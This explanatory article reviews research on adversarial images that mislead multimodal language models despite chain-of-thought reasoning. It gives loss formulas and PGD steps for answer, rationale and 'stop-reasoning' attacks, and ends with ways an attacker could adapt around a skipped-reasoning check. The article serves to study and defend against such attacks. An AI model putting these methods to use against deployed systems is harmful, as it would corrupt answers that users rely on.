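# Adversarial images against chain-of-thought reasoning in multimodal language models

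## Background: altered images and models that reason before answering

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read diagrams and answer questions about pictures. Changes to an image that a person hardly notices can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one, as they can with older image-recognition systems. An image altered on purpose to cause such an error is called an adversarial image.

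Many of these models can also write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before the final answer. The text containing these steps is the rationale. Written reasoning helps models with hard questions, and it might also make them harder to fool. Wang, Han and colleagues tested that idea by attacking three families of models with and without CoT. They presented the work, *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, at COLM 2024, a conference on language models.

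### From pixels to an answer

In most current systems, a vision encoder turns the image into numbers, and a connecting module converts those numbers into a form that the language model can use (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*). LLaVA-1.5, one of the models that Wang and colleagues attacked, is a simple example. It combines CLIP, a widely used vision encoder trained to match images with captions; a small two-layer network as the connector; and the language model Vicuna (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). The encoder divides a 336 by 336 pixel image into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and produces one list of numbers per patch, or 576 lists in total (*Imp*, 2024, a paper on models for mobile devices). The connector gives each list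 the same length as the lists that represent words, and the image and the question then enter the language model as a single sequence.

The language model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, which introduced the first LLaVA, wrote the probability of a whole answer as a product with one factor per token:

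p(answer | image, question) = p(token 1 | image, question) × p(token 2 | image, question, token 1) × …

The image appears in every factor, so altering the pixels can change any word of the output, including the letter of the final answer.

With CoT, the model writes its rationale before its answer. Wang and colleagues added an instruction after the question that asked for a rationale of at least three sentences, then an answer inferred from the question, the image and the rationale. The model thus predicts the answer letter partly from its own earlier sentences, which is why CoT might offer some protection against altered images. Suppose the question asks what stands in front of a building, and the rationale correctly mentions a bicycle and rules out trucks. To make the model choose "truck", a single small change to the image must either change the answer despite those sentences or corrupt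 them as well.

The objection is that the steps are not independent, because they all depend on the same altered image. If three steps each failed independently half the time, all three would fail together only one time in eight. But if the encoder has turned a panda into something like a monkey, every sentence of the rationale may describe the monkey. In *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model misperceives a scene and its later reasoning fails as a result, although their images contain visible distracting objects rather than small pixel changes. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *One Attack to Fool Them All* that greater reasoning effort did not reliably defend against their attack and sometimes amplified it.

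### Small changes and the budget that limits them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that an imperceptible change to an image could alter a network's prediction, and that the same altered images often misled other networks, even ones trained on different images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation and a fast, single-step way to compute such images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Multimodal language models are vulnerable too, through their vision encoders. In 2023, Yunqing Zhao and colleagues used the open models CLIP and BLIP to compute altered images that misled MiniGPT-4, as Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*.

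Without a limit on the changes, an attacker could simply swap in another picture. The usual limit is the perturbation budget, written ε:

max|v_org − v_adv| ≤ ε

Here v_org is the original image and v_adv is the altered one. The maximum is over all pixel values, so no value may change by more than ε, though all of them may change by that much at once. Wang and colleagues set ε to 16 in their main experiments, about 6% of the 0 to 255 range of pixel values.

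Changes of this size can matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values. With weights of average size 0.001, shifting each value by one unit in that direction increases the sum by about 339. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

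A budget of 16 allows a strong attack. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) considered 16 large and limited their own attacks to 1 and 4, which they described as hardly visible. Even a budget of 1 cut the accuracy of OpenFlamingo, which the later CoT study also tested, from 34.7% to 1.9% on OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that the model answered briefly and without reasoning. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found the standard CLIP encoder severely vulnerable at a budget of 8. Any accuracy that remains at 16 has therefore survived a much larger change than is needed to break a model that answers directly. However, a careful viewer may notice a change of 16 in smooth parts of a picture, such as a clear sky.

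### Projected gradient descent, with one pixel as the example

Wang and colleagues computed their images with projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the model moves away from the correct answer. It also needs the gradient of that loss, which tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. One step of the method is

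new image = Π(current image + α × sign(gradient))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. (The name speaks of descent because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss. The attacker wants the loss to rise.)

If a pixel has a value of 120 and the budget is 16, the altered value must stay between 104 and 136. This example uses a step size of 4.

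1. The attacker adds a little random noise to the image, which happens to move this value from 120 to 123.
2. The attacker runs the model on the noisy image and computes the loss and its gradient.
3. For this pixel the gradient is positive, so its value rises by 4, to 127. Every other value in the image also moves by 4, up or down according to its own sign. The size of the gradient plays no part.
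4. The projection checks the result. Since 127 lies within the budget, it stays.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4. If the sign remains positive, the value goes to 131, then 135, then 139. The last exceeds 136, and the projection puts it back to 136.

The sign can change along the way, because the effect of one pixel depends on all the others. If it does, the value comes down again. Values must also stay within the valid pixel range, so one that starts at 250 can rise only to 255.

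Goodfellow and colleagues' method takes a single step of this kind. Taking many steps makes the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better. Their experiments used image classifiers, and attacks on language models can need many more steps. When Schlarmann and Hein tried to make OpenFlamingo produce one exact sentence, they succeeded on no images after 10 steps, on 12% after 100 and on 83% after 5,000. Making a caption wrong in any way was much easier and worked well within 100 steps. Wang and colleagues allowed at most 200 steps. That suits an attacker who will accept any wrong answer, but it doesn't show how many of the answers that stayed correct would have changed under a longer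 attack.

### Attacks with and without the model's weights

PGD requires the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attack that uses the weights is called a white-box attack. The makers of commercial models don't release the weights, which is why Wang and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their experiments. An attacker can instead send such a model many queries and learn from the replies, or use a transfer attack, which computes the altered image on other models whose weights are public and then tries it on the target. The image may also work on the target because many multimodal models use CLIP or similar encoders. Jia and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both report that transfer attacks still mislead commercial models of 2026.

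White-box attacks are a harder test of a model's resistance than transfer attacks. Mądry and colleagues made a classifier of small photographs more resistant by training it on altered images, a method called adversarial training. It then kept an accuracy of 64% against transfer attacks but only 46% against the strongest white-box attacks. A defence may therefore look good against transferred images because the attacker lacks knowledge of the model.

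### The set-up of Wang and colleagues

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and may do. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knows the model completely and wants it to answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. The attacker may change the image within the budget but not the text. This fits a case where an honest user asks about an image that someone else has tampered with.

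The questions come from two datasets. A-OKVQA asks questions about everyday scenes that require common sense. ScienceQA draws on elementary and high school science lessons, and its questions come with written explanations. In both, the model picks one of several lettered choices, and only the letter in its answer sentence counts. Wang and colleagues attacked only questions that the model had answered correctly with CoT. Before any attack, accuracy on these questions is therefore 100% with CoT and lower without it. They measured resistance by accuracy under attack, the share of these questions that the model still answers correctly when the images have been altered.

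All the models date from 2023. MiniGPT4, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *MiniGPT-4*, condenses the output of its vision encoder and passes it through a single connecting layer into the language model Vicuna. Wang and colleagues used versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. OpenFlamingo, which Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) describe in *OpenFlamingo*, instead keeps the image out of the text sequence. Added layers let the text tokens draw on the image features as the model predicts the next token. The 9-billion-parameter version that Wang and colleagues attacked has one of these added layers at every fourth layer of the language model.

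These two models produced rationales when the prompt asked for them. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 did not, so Wang and colleagues first had to fine-tune it to produce CoT rationales. Before that, it had been trained on A-OKVQA, one of the two datasets in the experiment, as multiple-choice questions with an instruction to answer directly with the option's letter, without reasoning.

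### Gradients for text that the model has not yet written

Generated text is a harder target than a classifier's output. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so an attacker can raise the loss on the correct one, but a language model can word its reply in countless ways. Multiple-choice questions simplify the goal to a single letter, though with CoT that letter follows a rationale that also changes as the image changes. To know what the model would write about the current image, the attacker has to generate the text, which takes one run of the model per token. If a rationale and answer take 100 tokens, generating them at each of 200 attack steps takes 20,000 runs. Wang and colleagues judged full generation at every step too slow to be practical.

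As a shortcut, they first had the model write a complete output for the original image. At each attack step, they fed that text back in with the question and the current altered image. Because the text already exists, the model can compute its predictions for every position in one run, each based on the image and the words before it. The attacker computes the loss from these predictions, then calculates how changes to each pixel would affect it. Schlarmann and Hein had done much the same, using a fixed caption or answer from the dataset as the text.

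As the image changes, the old text becomes less like what the model would now write. Wang and colleagues therefore had the model generate a fresh output from the latest altered image every 10 steps. (Their pseudocode uses the original image both here and for the one-run predictions. This looks like a slip, since the main text and the written explanation both specify the altered image.) The 100-token example then takes roughly 2,200 runs, about a ninth of the full number.

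This shortcut weakens the attack somewhat, because between refreshes the gradient is computed on text that the model might no longer produce. The attack also stops as soon as the predicted answer is wrong. A full generation then decides the result, and if the model answers correctly after all, Wang and colleagues do not attack that image again. Neither problem matters much when the reply is one short sentence, because there is little earlier text to go out of date, but a long rationale has much more. Some of the accuracy that a model keeps with CoT may therefore come from the shortcut in the attack rather than from the reasoning.

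## Attacking the answer and attacking the reasoning text

When a model uses CoT, an attacker can target the letter of the chosen option or the rationale before it. Wang and colleagues designed an attack for each. Both attacks use PGD with the one-run shortcut and differ only in the loss.

### The answer attack

The answer attack leaves the rationale out of the loss and works on the letter alone:

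L_answer = CE(g(t_adv), g(t_clean))

Here t_clean is the model's output for the original image and t_adv is its output for the altered one. The function g extracts the choice letter from an output. CE is the cross-entropy, which here equals −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct letter. The letter in t_clean is always correct because of how the researchers selected the questions. If the attacker lowers p from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30. The attack needs no rationale, so researchers can also run it on a model that answers directly and compare the results with and without CoT.

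An attack on the answer usually changes the rationale too. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, after the answer attack altered a picture of a panda, the model described the black patches around the panda's eyes as sunglasses and classified the animal as a cartoon monkey. In another, the model mistook a panda for a bison and described the picture as a black and white photograph of a large bison with a shaggy coat, attributing the colours of the panda's fur to the photograph. The attack did not target these descriptions, but a change to the image that makes the answer letter for "bison" more likely can also make words about a bison more likely.

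### The rationale attack

This observation led Wang and colleagues to attack the rationale deliberately. They kept the loss on the letter and added a second term:

L_rationale = KL(r_adv, r_clean) + L_answer

The symbols r_adv and r_clean stand for the rationale parts of the two outputs. To separate them from the answer, the researchers split each output into sentences and counted everything before the sentence with the answer letter as rationale. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. At a single position in the text it is

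KL = Σ p_adv × ln(p_adv / p_clean)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p_adv and p_clean are the probabilities of a token with the altered and the original image. The result is zero if the two images lead to the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge.

Suppose that at some position the model gives "monkey" a probability of 0.9 and "panda" 0.1 for the original image, and 0.2 and 0.8 for the altered image. The divergence is then 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. It would be the same if the two words were "large" and "big", so the formula rewards a harmless change of wording as much as a change in which animal the model identifies.

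### Accuracy under the two attacks

The table gives accuracy in percent, for MiniGPT4 in its 7-billion-parameter version. With CoT and no attack, every row would start at 100%.

| Model | Dataset | No CoT, no attack | No CoT, answer attack | CoT, answer attack | CoT, rationale attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4 | A-OKVQA | 61.38 | 0.76 | 16.06 | 29.06 |
| MiniGPT4 | ScienceQA | 66.28 | 1.17 | 31.51 | 44.40 |
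| OpenFlamingo | A-OKVQA | 34.80 | 3.52 | 11.14 | 10.79 |
| OpenFlamingo | ScienceQA | 34.55 | 3.66 | 34.73 | 28.87 |
| LLaVA | A-OKVQA | 92.21 | 0.74 | 36.22 | 21.88 |
| LLaVA | ScienceQA | 83.17 | 1.13 | 56.96 | 49.27 |

Without CoT, the answer attack left no model with more than 4% accuracy. With CoT, accuracy under the same attack ranged from about 11% to 57%. The rationale attack lowered accuracy more than the answer attack did on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, though the difference was less than half a percentage point for OpenFlamingo on A-OKVQA. On MiniGPT4, it lowered accuracy less than the answer attack did on both datasets.

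Wang and colleagues also tried the harder task of making MiniGPT4 choose one particular wrong option, picked at random. On ScienceQA, the answer attack succeeded on 85.27% of questions without CoT and 49.87% with it, while the rationale attack succeeded on 38.22%. The corresponding rates on A-OKVQA were 86.92%, 61.19% and 52.23%.

The abstract describes the improvement from CoT as marginal, while the introduction calls the models with CoT considerably more robust. "Marginal" suits OpenFlamingo's improvement on A-OKVQA but is an odd description of LLaVA's improvement on ScienceQA, from 1.13% to 56.96%.

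### Why a rationale might protect the answer

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to how hard it is to change the rationale and the answer at once. When answer attacks on models with CoT succeeded, the rationale had also changed in 100% of cases for MiniGPT4, 97.89% for LLaVA and 84.25% for OpenFlamingo.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because a noisy image can change the wording of a long text whether or not the answer changes. It would be more useful to compare them with the attacks that failed. The researchers came closer to that comparison by sorting 100 A-OKVQA samples per model by hand, all from the rationale attack. They called a change "key" if it affected words needed to work out the correct answer, and "trivial" if it affected only other words. Key changes were much more common when the attack had succeeded. When the rationale had not changed, or had changed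 only trivially, the model tended to keep its correct answer.

This fits their explanation but doesn't establish which change caused which. In their example of a key change, the important word in the rationale is the answer itself, stated before the model picks the letter. A model that now sees a truck will write "truck" in the rationale and then choose the letter for "truck", so both would change even if the letter depended mostly on the image.

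CoT gave almost no protection in the ImageNet test. Wang and colleagues turned parts of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into multiple-choice questions that asked only for the class of the image, using sets of 4, 8 and 16 randomly picked classes. Without CoT, the answer attack reduced accuracy to zero on all three sets. With CoT, accuracy on the three sets was 4.19%, 1.06% and 3.32% under the answer attack, and 4.71%, 0.00% and 2.42% under the rationale attack.

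Wang and colleagues think CoT does little for robustness on simple tasks that need no reasoning. But the model wrote rationales here too, and the bison example comes from this kind of question. If having to change both the rationale and the answer were enough to hinder an attacker, it should have done so here. More likely, the number of separate facts behind an answer matters. In a classification question, the rationale and the answer letter both depend on what the object is, so one error about the object changes both. A question about why a person in a picture is holding an umbrella may depend on the person, the umbrella, the weather and some common sense. The main table is consistent with this explanation, since all three models kept more accuracy under the answer attack on ScienceQA than on A-OKVQA, which Wang and colleagues consider the easier dataset. However, none of their experiments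 varied only the number of facts.

### How closely answers follow the text already written

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rationale itself keeps a model from changing its answer, using 15 open models and 800 pairs of pictures. After a model had reasoned about one picture, the researchers kept its reasoning text but replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different correct answer. They then added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the figure again" and let the model continue. In one geometry problem, the angle in the diagram changed from 60° to 50°, but the model went on calculating with 60°.

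Qwen3-VL-235B has a Thinking version, trained to reason at length, and an Instruct version, trained to follow instructions. The Thinking version answered 84% to 89% of the questions correctly when it saw either picture alone, but only 34.1% after the swap. The Instruct version fell from above 80% to 61.3%. Both models had full access to the new picture, because they processed the whole text again together with it. The more of the earlier reasoning Shi and colleagues kept, the more accuracy dropped.

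The models could still detect the difference. When the user told the Thinking version in a new turn to check the image again, its accuracy recovered to 85.4% with all the old reasoning still in place. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, doubling the weight on the image while the model continued its reasoning raised accuracy after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8%.

Other work is consistent with this. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracked the reasoning of 18 models and found that they tended to reinforce an early answer instead of revising it. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) examined models whose reasoning mixes text with visual steps. Changing the textual steps altered the predictions considerably, but changing the visual steps hardly affected them.

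So an answer can depend heavily on the rationale, as Wang and colleagues supposed. Whether this protects the model depends on what the rationale contains. In the swap experiment, the model wrote its rationale about an unaltered picture. In an attack, the altered image is present from the first word, and the same dependence can carry an early error through to the answer. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, measured this by inserting one false detail into the reasoning of five models about 100 short videos. If the detail concerned an object in the first step, the models adopted or justified the error in 76% to 92% of cases and explicitly corrected it in at most 3%. False attributes, such as a wrong colour, did less harm. This difference resembles the division into key and trivial changes, but the effect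 on the answer is clearer here because the researchers chose the error.

The image still has some direct influence on the answer. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly with CoT. In 33.8% of these errors, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning, yet on average the image still supported the correct option more than the wrong one. Without changing the rationale, they then shifted a limited amount of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image while it wrote the final answer. This corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of the right ones wrong. An attacker can therefore target the answer through the rationale or directly through the image.

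All of these experiments used newer models than Wang and colleagues did, and none used adversarial noise. The rationales in these experiments were also often far longer. A rationale of three or four sentences may influence the answer less than pages of mathematical reasoning do.

### The effect of selecting the questions

The main table overstates the gain from CoT because of how Wang and colleagues selected the questions. Accuracy without CoT was only 34.55% to 92.21% before any attack, so the condition with CoT started higher. The selection also keeps every question that the model got right by luck with CoT, with no matching allowance for lucky answers without CoT. This could matter a lot for OpenFlamingo, whose 34.80% accuracy on A-OKVQA without CoT is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

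The raw figures can be misleading. On ScienceQA, for example, OpenFlamingo scored 34.73% with CoT under the answer attack, slightly more than the 34.55% it scored with neither CoT nor an attack.

A rough correction is to divide accuracy under attack by accuracy before it. Without CoT, OpenFlamingo's accuracy on A-OKVQA fell from 34.80% to 3.52%, so it kept about 10% of its correct answers. With CoT it kept 11.14%, so the gain almost disappears. On ScienceQA it kept about 11% without CoT and 34.73% with it. MiniGPT4 kept 1% to 2% on either dataset without CoT, compared with 16.06% on A-OKVQA and 31.51% on ScienceQA with it.

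LLaVA's gain from CoT remains even after a worst-case correction for questions that it could answer only with CoT. Before the attack, it answered 83.17% of the selected ScienceQA questions correctly without CoT, and the other 16.83% only with CoT. If it still answered all of that second group correctly under attack with CoT, they would account for 16.83 of the 56.96 points, leaving 40.13 points among the questions that it could answer both ways. That is about 48% of those questions, compared with about 1% without CoT. The same calculation for A-OKVQA gives at least 31%, compared with about 1%. It sets no useful lower limit for MiniGPT4 or OpenFlamingo, because they answered too many of their questions correctly only with CoT.

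### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Selection cannot explain LLaVA's result, but a weak attack might explain part of it. This is an inference from the method and the figures, not a claim by Wang and colleagues.

The answer attack computes its gradient while an old rationale stays fixed. If that rationale mentions a bicycle in front of the building, the gradient shows how to make the letter for "truck" more likely after a sentence about a bicycle. It doesn't show how to make the model write a different sentence, because choosing a word is a discrete step and gradients don't pass through it. The attacker therefore searches for an image that overrides the text, although a smaller change to the image might have altered the text. The swap experiment suggests that overriding the text can be hard, since even an image with a different correct answer often failed to change the outcome once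 the reasoning was in place.

A fixed rationale may also make the model nearly certain of its answer letter. In a small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned and answered, then did so again with its earlier text still in view. After one round, the probability of its answer was close to 1. A single round of reasoning has a similar but weaker effect. As the probability of the correct letter approaches 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero. Rounding errors can then determine some of the signs that set the direction of PGD's steps, although the steps don't get shorter. Refreshing the rationale every 10 steps helps only if the new text has stopped supporting the correct answer.

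The rationale attack gives the attacker a gradient for changing the text. However, the KL term pushes the text away from its earlier wording without pushing it towards any wrong answer, and the formula has no weight to balance the two terms. Most words in a long rationale are trivial, and the effort spent changing them may explain why MiniGPT4 still scored 29.06% on A-OKVQA under this attack, compared with 16.06% under the simpler answer attack. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the difficulty of finding and changing the crucial words, but that difficulty applies to this particular loss, and a better-targeted one might avoid it.

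Their test with a smaller budget is the clearest sign that the search was poor. Under the answer attack, MiniGPT4 with CoT kept 25.55% accuracy on ScienceQA at a budget of 8 and 31.51% at a budget of 16. Every image allowed at 8 is also allowed at 16, so an attacker who always found the best image could never do worse with the larger budget. In the three other comparisons between these budgets for the answer attack with CoT, accuracy fell as expected, but MiniGPT4's accuracy on A-OKVQA fell only from 17.59% to 16.06%.

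The two attacks also succeed on different questions. Wang and colleagues print two examples where, of these two attacks, only the answer attack worked, and two where only the rationale attack did. An attacker with access to the model can try both and keep whichever image works. Accuracy against that attacker is at most the lower figure in each row of the table, and it is lower still if the attack that is weaker overall succeeds on any question where the other fails.

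## Making the model skip its reasoning

Under the answer attack and the rationale attack, the model still writes a rationale, which the attacker has to override or corrupt. Wang and colleagues designed a third attack, the stop-reasoning attack, to avoid this. It alters the image so that the model ignores the instruction to reason and answers in its first sentence.

### How the attack works

The prompt asks the model to state its answer in a fixed form, "The answer is.", with the letter of an option in the brackets. The attack uses this sentence as a template, with the brackets left empty and the token that ends the output placed after it. The loss is

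L_stop = −CE(t_adv, t_tar) + L_answer

where t_tar is the template and L_answer is the answer attack's loss on the choice letter. PGD raises the total. The first cross-entropy is large when the template is an unlikely start to the output, so it carries a minus sign: the loss rises as the template becomes more likely. L_answer has no minus sign, because the attacker wants the correct letter to become less likely.

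Suppose the model gives the word "answer" a probability of 0.01 where the template has it, so the cross-entropy there is 4.61. If a change to the image raises the probability to 0.9, the cross-entropy falls to 0.11 and the loss rises by 4.5. Lowering the probability of the correct letter from 0.9 to 0.1 adds about 2.2 more to the loss.

The other two attacks stop as soon as the predicted answer is wrong. This one also checks that the answer comes from the first sentence, so a wrong answer at the end of a rationale doesn't end the search.

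In one example, the model is shown a picture of a panda and asked to classify it. Given the original picture, it describes the animal and then chooses "giant panda". Its descriptions of such pictures tend to open with "The image depicts", which shares its first word with the template. If the altered image makes "answer" more likely than "image" as the second word, the model continues along the template and reaches the brackets without having written anything about a panda. The other loss term makes the panda's letter less likely, and the model answers "(A) howler monkey" without giving reasons. Under the answer attack, it described a cartoon monkey in sunglasses before answering.

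This search is probably easier than the one in the rationale attack, because the template is short and the same for every question. The attack also avoids much of the trouble with outdated text, because once the rationale has disappeared and the attacker refreshes the output, the gradient for the answer letter no longer depends on several sentences that support the correct answer.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Model with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had earlier tried a cruder version on MM-CoT, a model that writes its rationale in one stage and chooses its answer in a second. Their version had no template and no term for the answer letter. It only made the end-of-output token more likely throughout the rationale, so that the second stage had less text to work from. On 2,000 ScienceQA questions, accuracy fell from 67.95% to 24.65%,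 compared with 41.75% under an attack on the answer. The search had up to 200 chances to find a wrong answer and stopped at the first one. Longer rationales were more vulnerable, with original outputs averaging 187 tokens where the attack succeeded and 118 where it failed. In 20 samples that the researchers inspected, the crucial information came towards the end of the rationale, where an early stop would cut it off.

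### How much of the gain disappears

The table compares models with CoT under the stop-reasoning attack to models without CoT under the answer attack. The last column shows how much of the difference CoT made under the answer attack was removed by the stop-reasoning attack, as a share of that difference. MiniGPT4 is again the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Model | Dataset | No CoT, answer attack (accuracy, %) | CoT, stop-reasoning attack (accuracy, %) | Share of the gain removed (%) |
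|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4 | A-OKVQA | 0.76 | 2.87 | 86 |
| MiniGPT4 | ScienceQA | 1.17 | 11.20 | 67 |
| OpenFlamingo | A-OKVQA | 3.52 | 4.95 | 81 |
| OpenFlamingo | ScienceQA | 3.66 | 20.04 | 47 |
| LLaVA | A-OKVQA | 0.74 | 12.02 | 68 |
| LLaVA | ScienceQA | 1.13 | 22.39 | 62 |

The stop-reasoning attack lowered accuracy more than either of the other attacks in every row of the table. On the ImageNet questions, where CoT had given little protection, it left accuracy at 0.52% or less. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack eliminates the extra robustness from CoT. This is nearly true for MiniGPT4 and OpenFlamingo on A-OKVQA, but it overstates the results as a whole. On ScienceQA, LLaVA under attack was still about twenty times as accurate with CoT as without it, and OpenFlamingo kept more than half of its gain from CoT.

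Part of what remains may come from how the questions were selected. On ScienceQA, LLaVA could answer 16.83% of them only with CoT. If it still answered all of those correctly under the stop-reasoning attack, it answered just 7% of the others correctly, compared with about 1% without CoT. If it got all of those wrong, it answered 27% of the others correctly. The true figure is between 7% and 27%, probably closer to 27%, because questions that need reasoning are the most likely to go wrong when the model skips it.

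For the same reason, stopping the reasoning can lower accuracy even if the attack doesn't directly target the answer letter. Without CoT, OpenFlamingo answers only about 35% of its selected questions correctly on unaltered images, so an attack that only stopped its reasoning could cut accuracy from 100% to around that level. LLaVA would still answer 92% of its A-OKVQA questions correctly, so nearly all the loss in accuracy there must come from targeting the letter.

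Some of the remaining accuracy may also come from samples in which the attack failed to stop the reasoning. For LLaVA on ScienceQA, this could explain the whole gap only if the model kept reasoning in more than a fifth of the samples. The attack also has to stop the reasoning and change the answer within the same limit on pixel changes. A model without CoT already answers directly, so the attacker can use every pixel change to make the correct letter less likely. The stop-reasoning attack must also overcome an instruction to reason, and changes that make the direct-answer template more likely don't necessarily make the correct letter less likely.

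In two of the successful examples that Wang and colleagues print, the model stopped before giving any answer. The template ends with the end-of-output token, which may encourage this. A missing answer lowers accuracy as much as a confident wrong one, but the user can see that something has gone wrong and ask again.

### A smaller budget

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on MiniGPT4 and OpenFlamingo with a budget of 8. The stop-reasoning attack was again the strongest of the three against CoT, but its results varied widely. On A-OKVQA, it reduced accuracy to 2.68% for MiniGPT4 and 6.47% for OpenFlamingo, slightly above the 0.96% and 4.19% under the answer attack without CoT. MiniGPT4's accuracy was slightly lower than with a budget of 16, which is another sign that the search often missed the best image.

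With the smaller budget, MiniGPT4 kept 16.93% accuracy on ScienceQA, compared with 3.12% without CoT, and OpenFlamingo kept 31.71%, compared with 7.13%. OpenFlamingo kept about three quarters of its gain from CoT. It scores 34.55% on these questions when it answers directly about unaltered images, so the attack did little more harm than asking it not to reason.

### Missing reasoning as a warning sign

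The stop-reasoning attack leaves an obvious trace. If the prompt asks for at least three sentences of reasoning and the model returns only a letter, software could reject the answer or run the model again. Wang and colleagues leave defences against the attack to future work.

The number of false alarms depends on how often a model skips its reasoning on unaltered images. Wang and colleagues could count these cases, because they attacked only samples in which the model had reasoned about the original image and had to set the others aside.

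In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) gave several newer models 1,000 misleading yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an ordinary photograph. InternVL3-8B wrote out reasoning for only half of them. When it skipped the reasoning, 13.1% of its "yes" answers were wrong, compared with 6.0% (17 of 284) when it reasoned. Missing reasoning was therefore a sign of error, though the two rates are rough because there were only 40 such errors in total, and the questions on which the model skipped its reasoning may have differed in other ways. It would still have been nearly useless as an alarm, because rejecting every answer without reasoning would have discarded about half of the model's answers, and almost 87% of the "yes" answers among them were right.

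Other models in the same test hardly ever skipped their reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reasoned on every question and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking on 99% of them, so an answer without reasoning from either would be unusual enough to justify checking. On a harder set of 951 questions, Singal found 118 cases in which the Qwen model wrote no reasoning, but it didn't commit to an answer in those cases either, so rejecting them would have lost no answers. False alarms are therefore a serious problem mainly for models that choose when to reason.

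A more serious difficulty is that an attacker who knows about the defence could adapt by adding a few empty sentences to the template before the answer. This would pass a length check, but the attacker would have to control more text. An operator might do better to rerun the model with the opening words of a rationale already in place. The model could then no longer start with the template, so the attacker would have to deal with a rationale. MiniGPT4's accuracy on A-OKVQA was 16.06% under the answer attack and 2.87% under the stop-reasoning attack, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy this defence could recover, though the model would still not be robust.

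### Shortening and lengthening reasoning by other means

Skipping the reasoning does not necessarily harm a model when the image is unaltered. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested this on five models derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train these models to reason. The Stop-Think test left the images unchanged but filled in the reasoning section in advance with only a statement that the final answer should follow, then closed the section.

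Across five sets of questions, mostly about the position of objects, accuracy rose by up to 6.15 percentage points in 12 of the 25 comparisons, fell by up to 2.25 points in 12 and stayed the same in one. But the models consistently became less certain. The entropy of the answer, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, increased in all 20 comparisons for which Zhao and colleagues list it. For Video-R1 on one dataset, it rose from 0.15 to 4.13.

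This may help explain why the stop-reasoning attack works. A model that answers directly can be right about an unaltered image and still be less sure of its answer, so a smaller perturbation may be enough to change it. The Stop-Think test doesn't establish this, because it didn't use adversarial images. It does suggest that if the attack worked on these models, the harm would come mainly from the term that targets the answer letter, as it apparently did for LLaVA.

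An image can also make a model reason for longer. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) added distracting material to pictures and asked simple questions about them, such as what one should know about cats. One altered picture showed a cat in the style of abstract art and included facts about cats in Swahili. The altered images increased the number of reasoning tokens by a factor of 2.7 for Kimi K2.6, 2.2 for GPT-5 and 1.5 for Sonnet 5. The purpose was to raise the cost of an answer while keeping its content correct, so the attack is in a sense the reverse of stop-reasoning. The test used only 15 ordinary and 15 altered images, and the additions were visible to human viewers.

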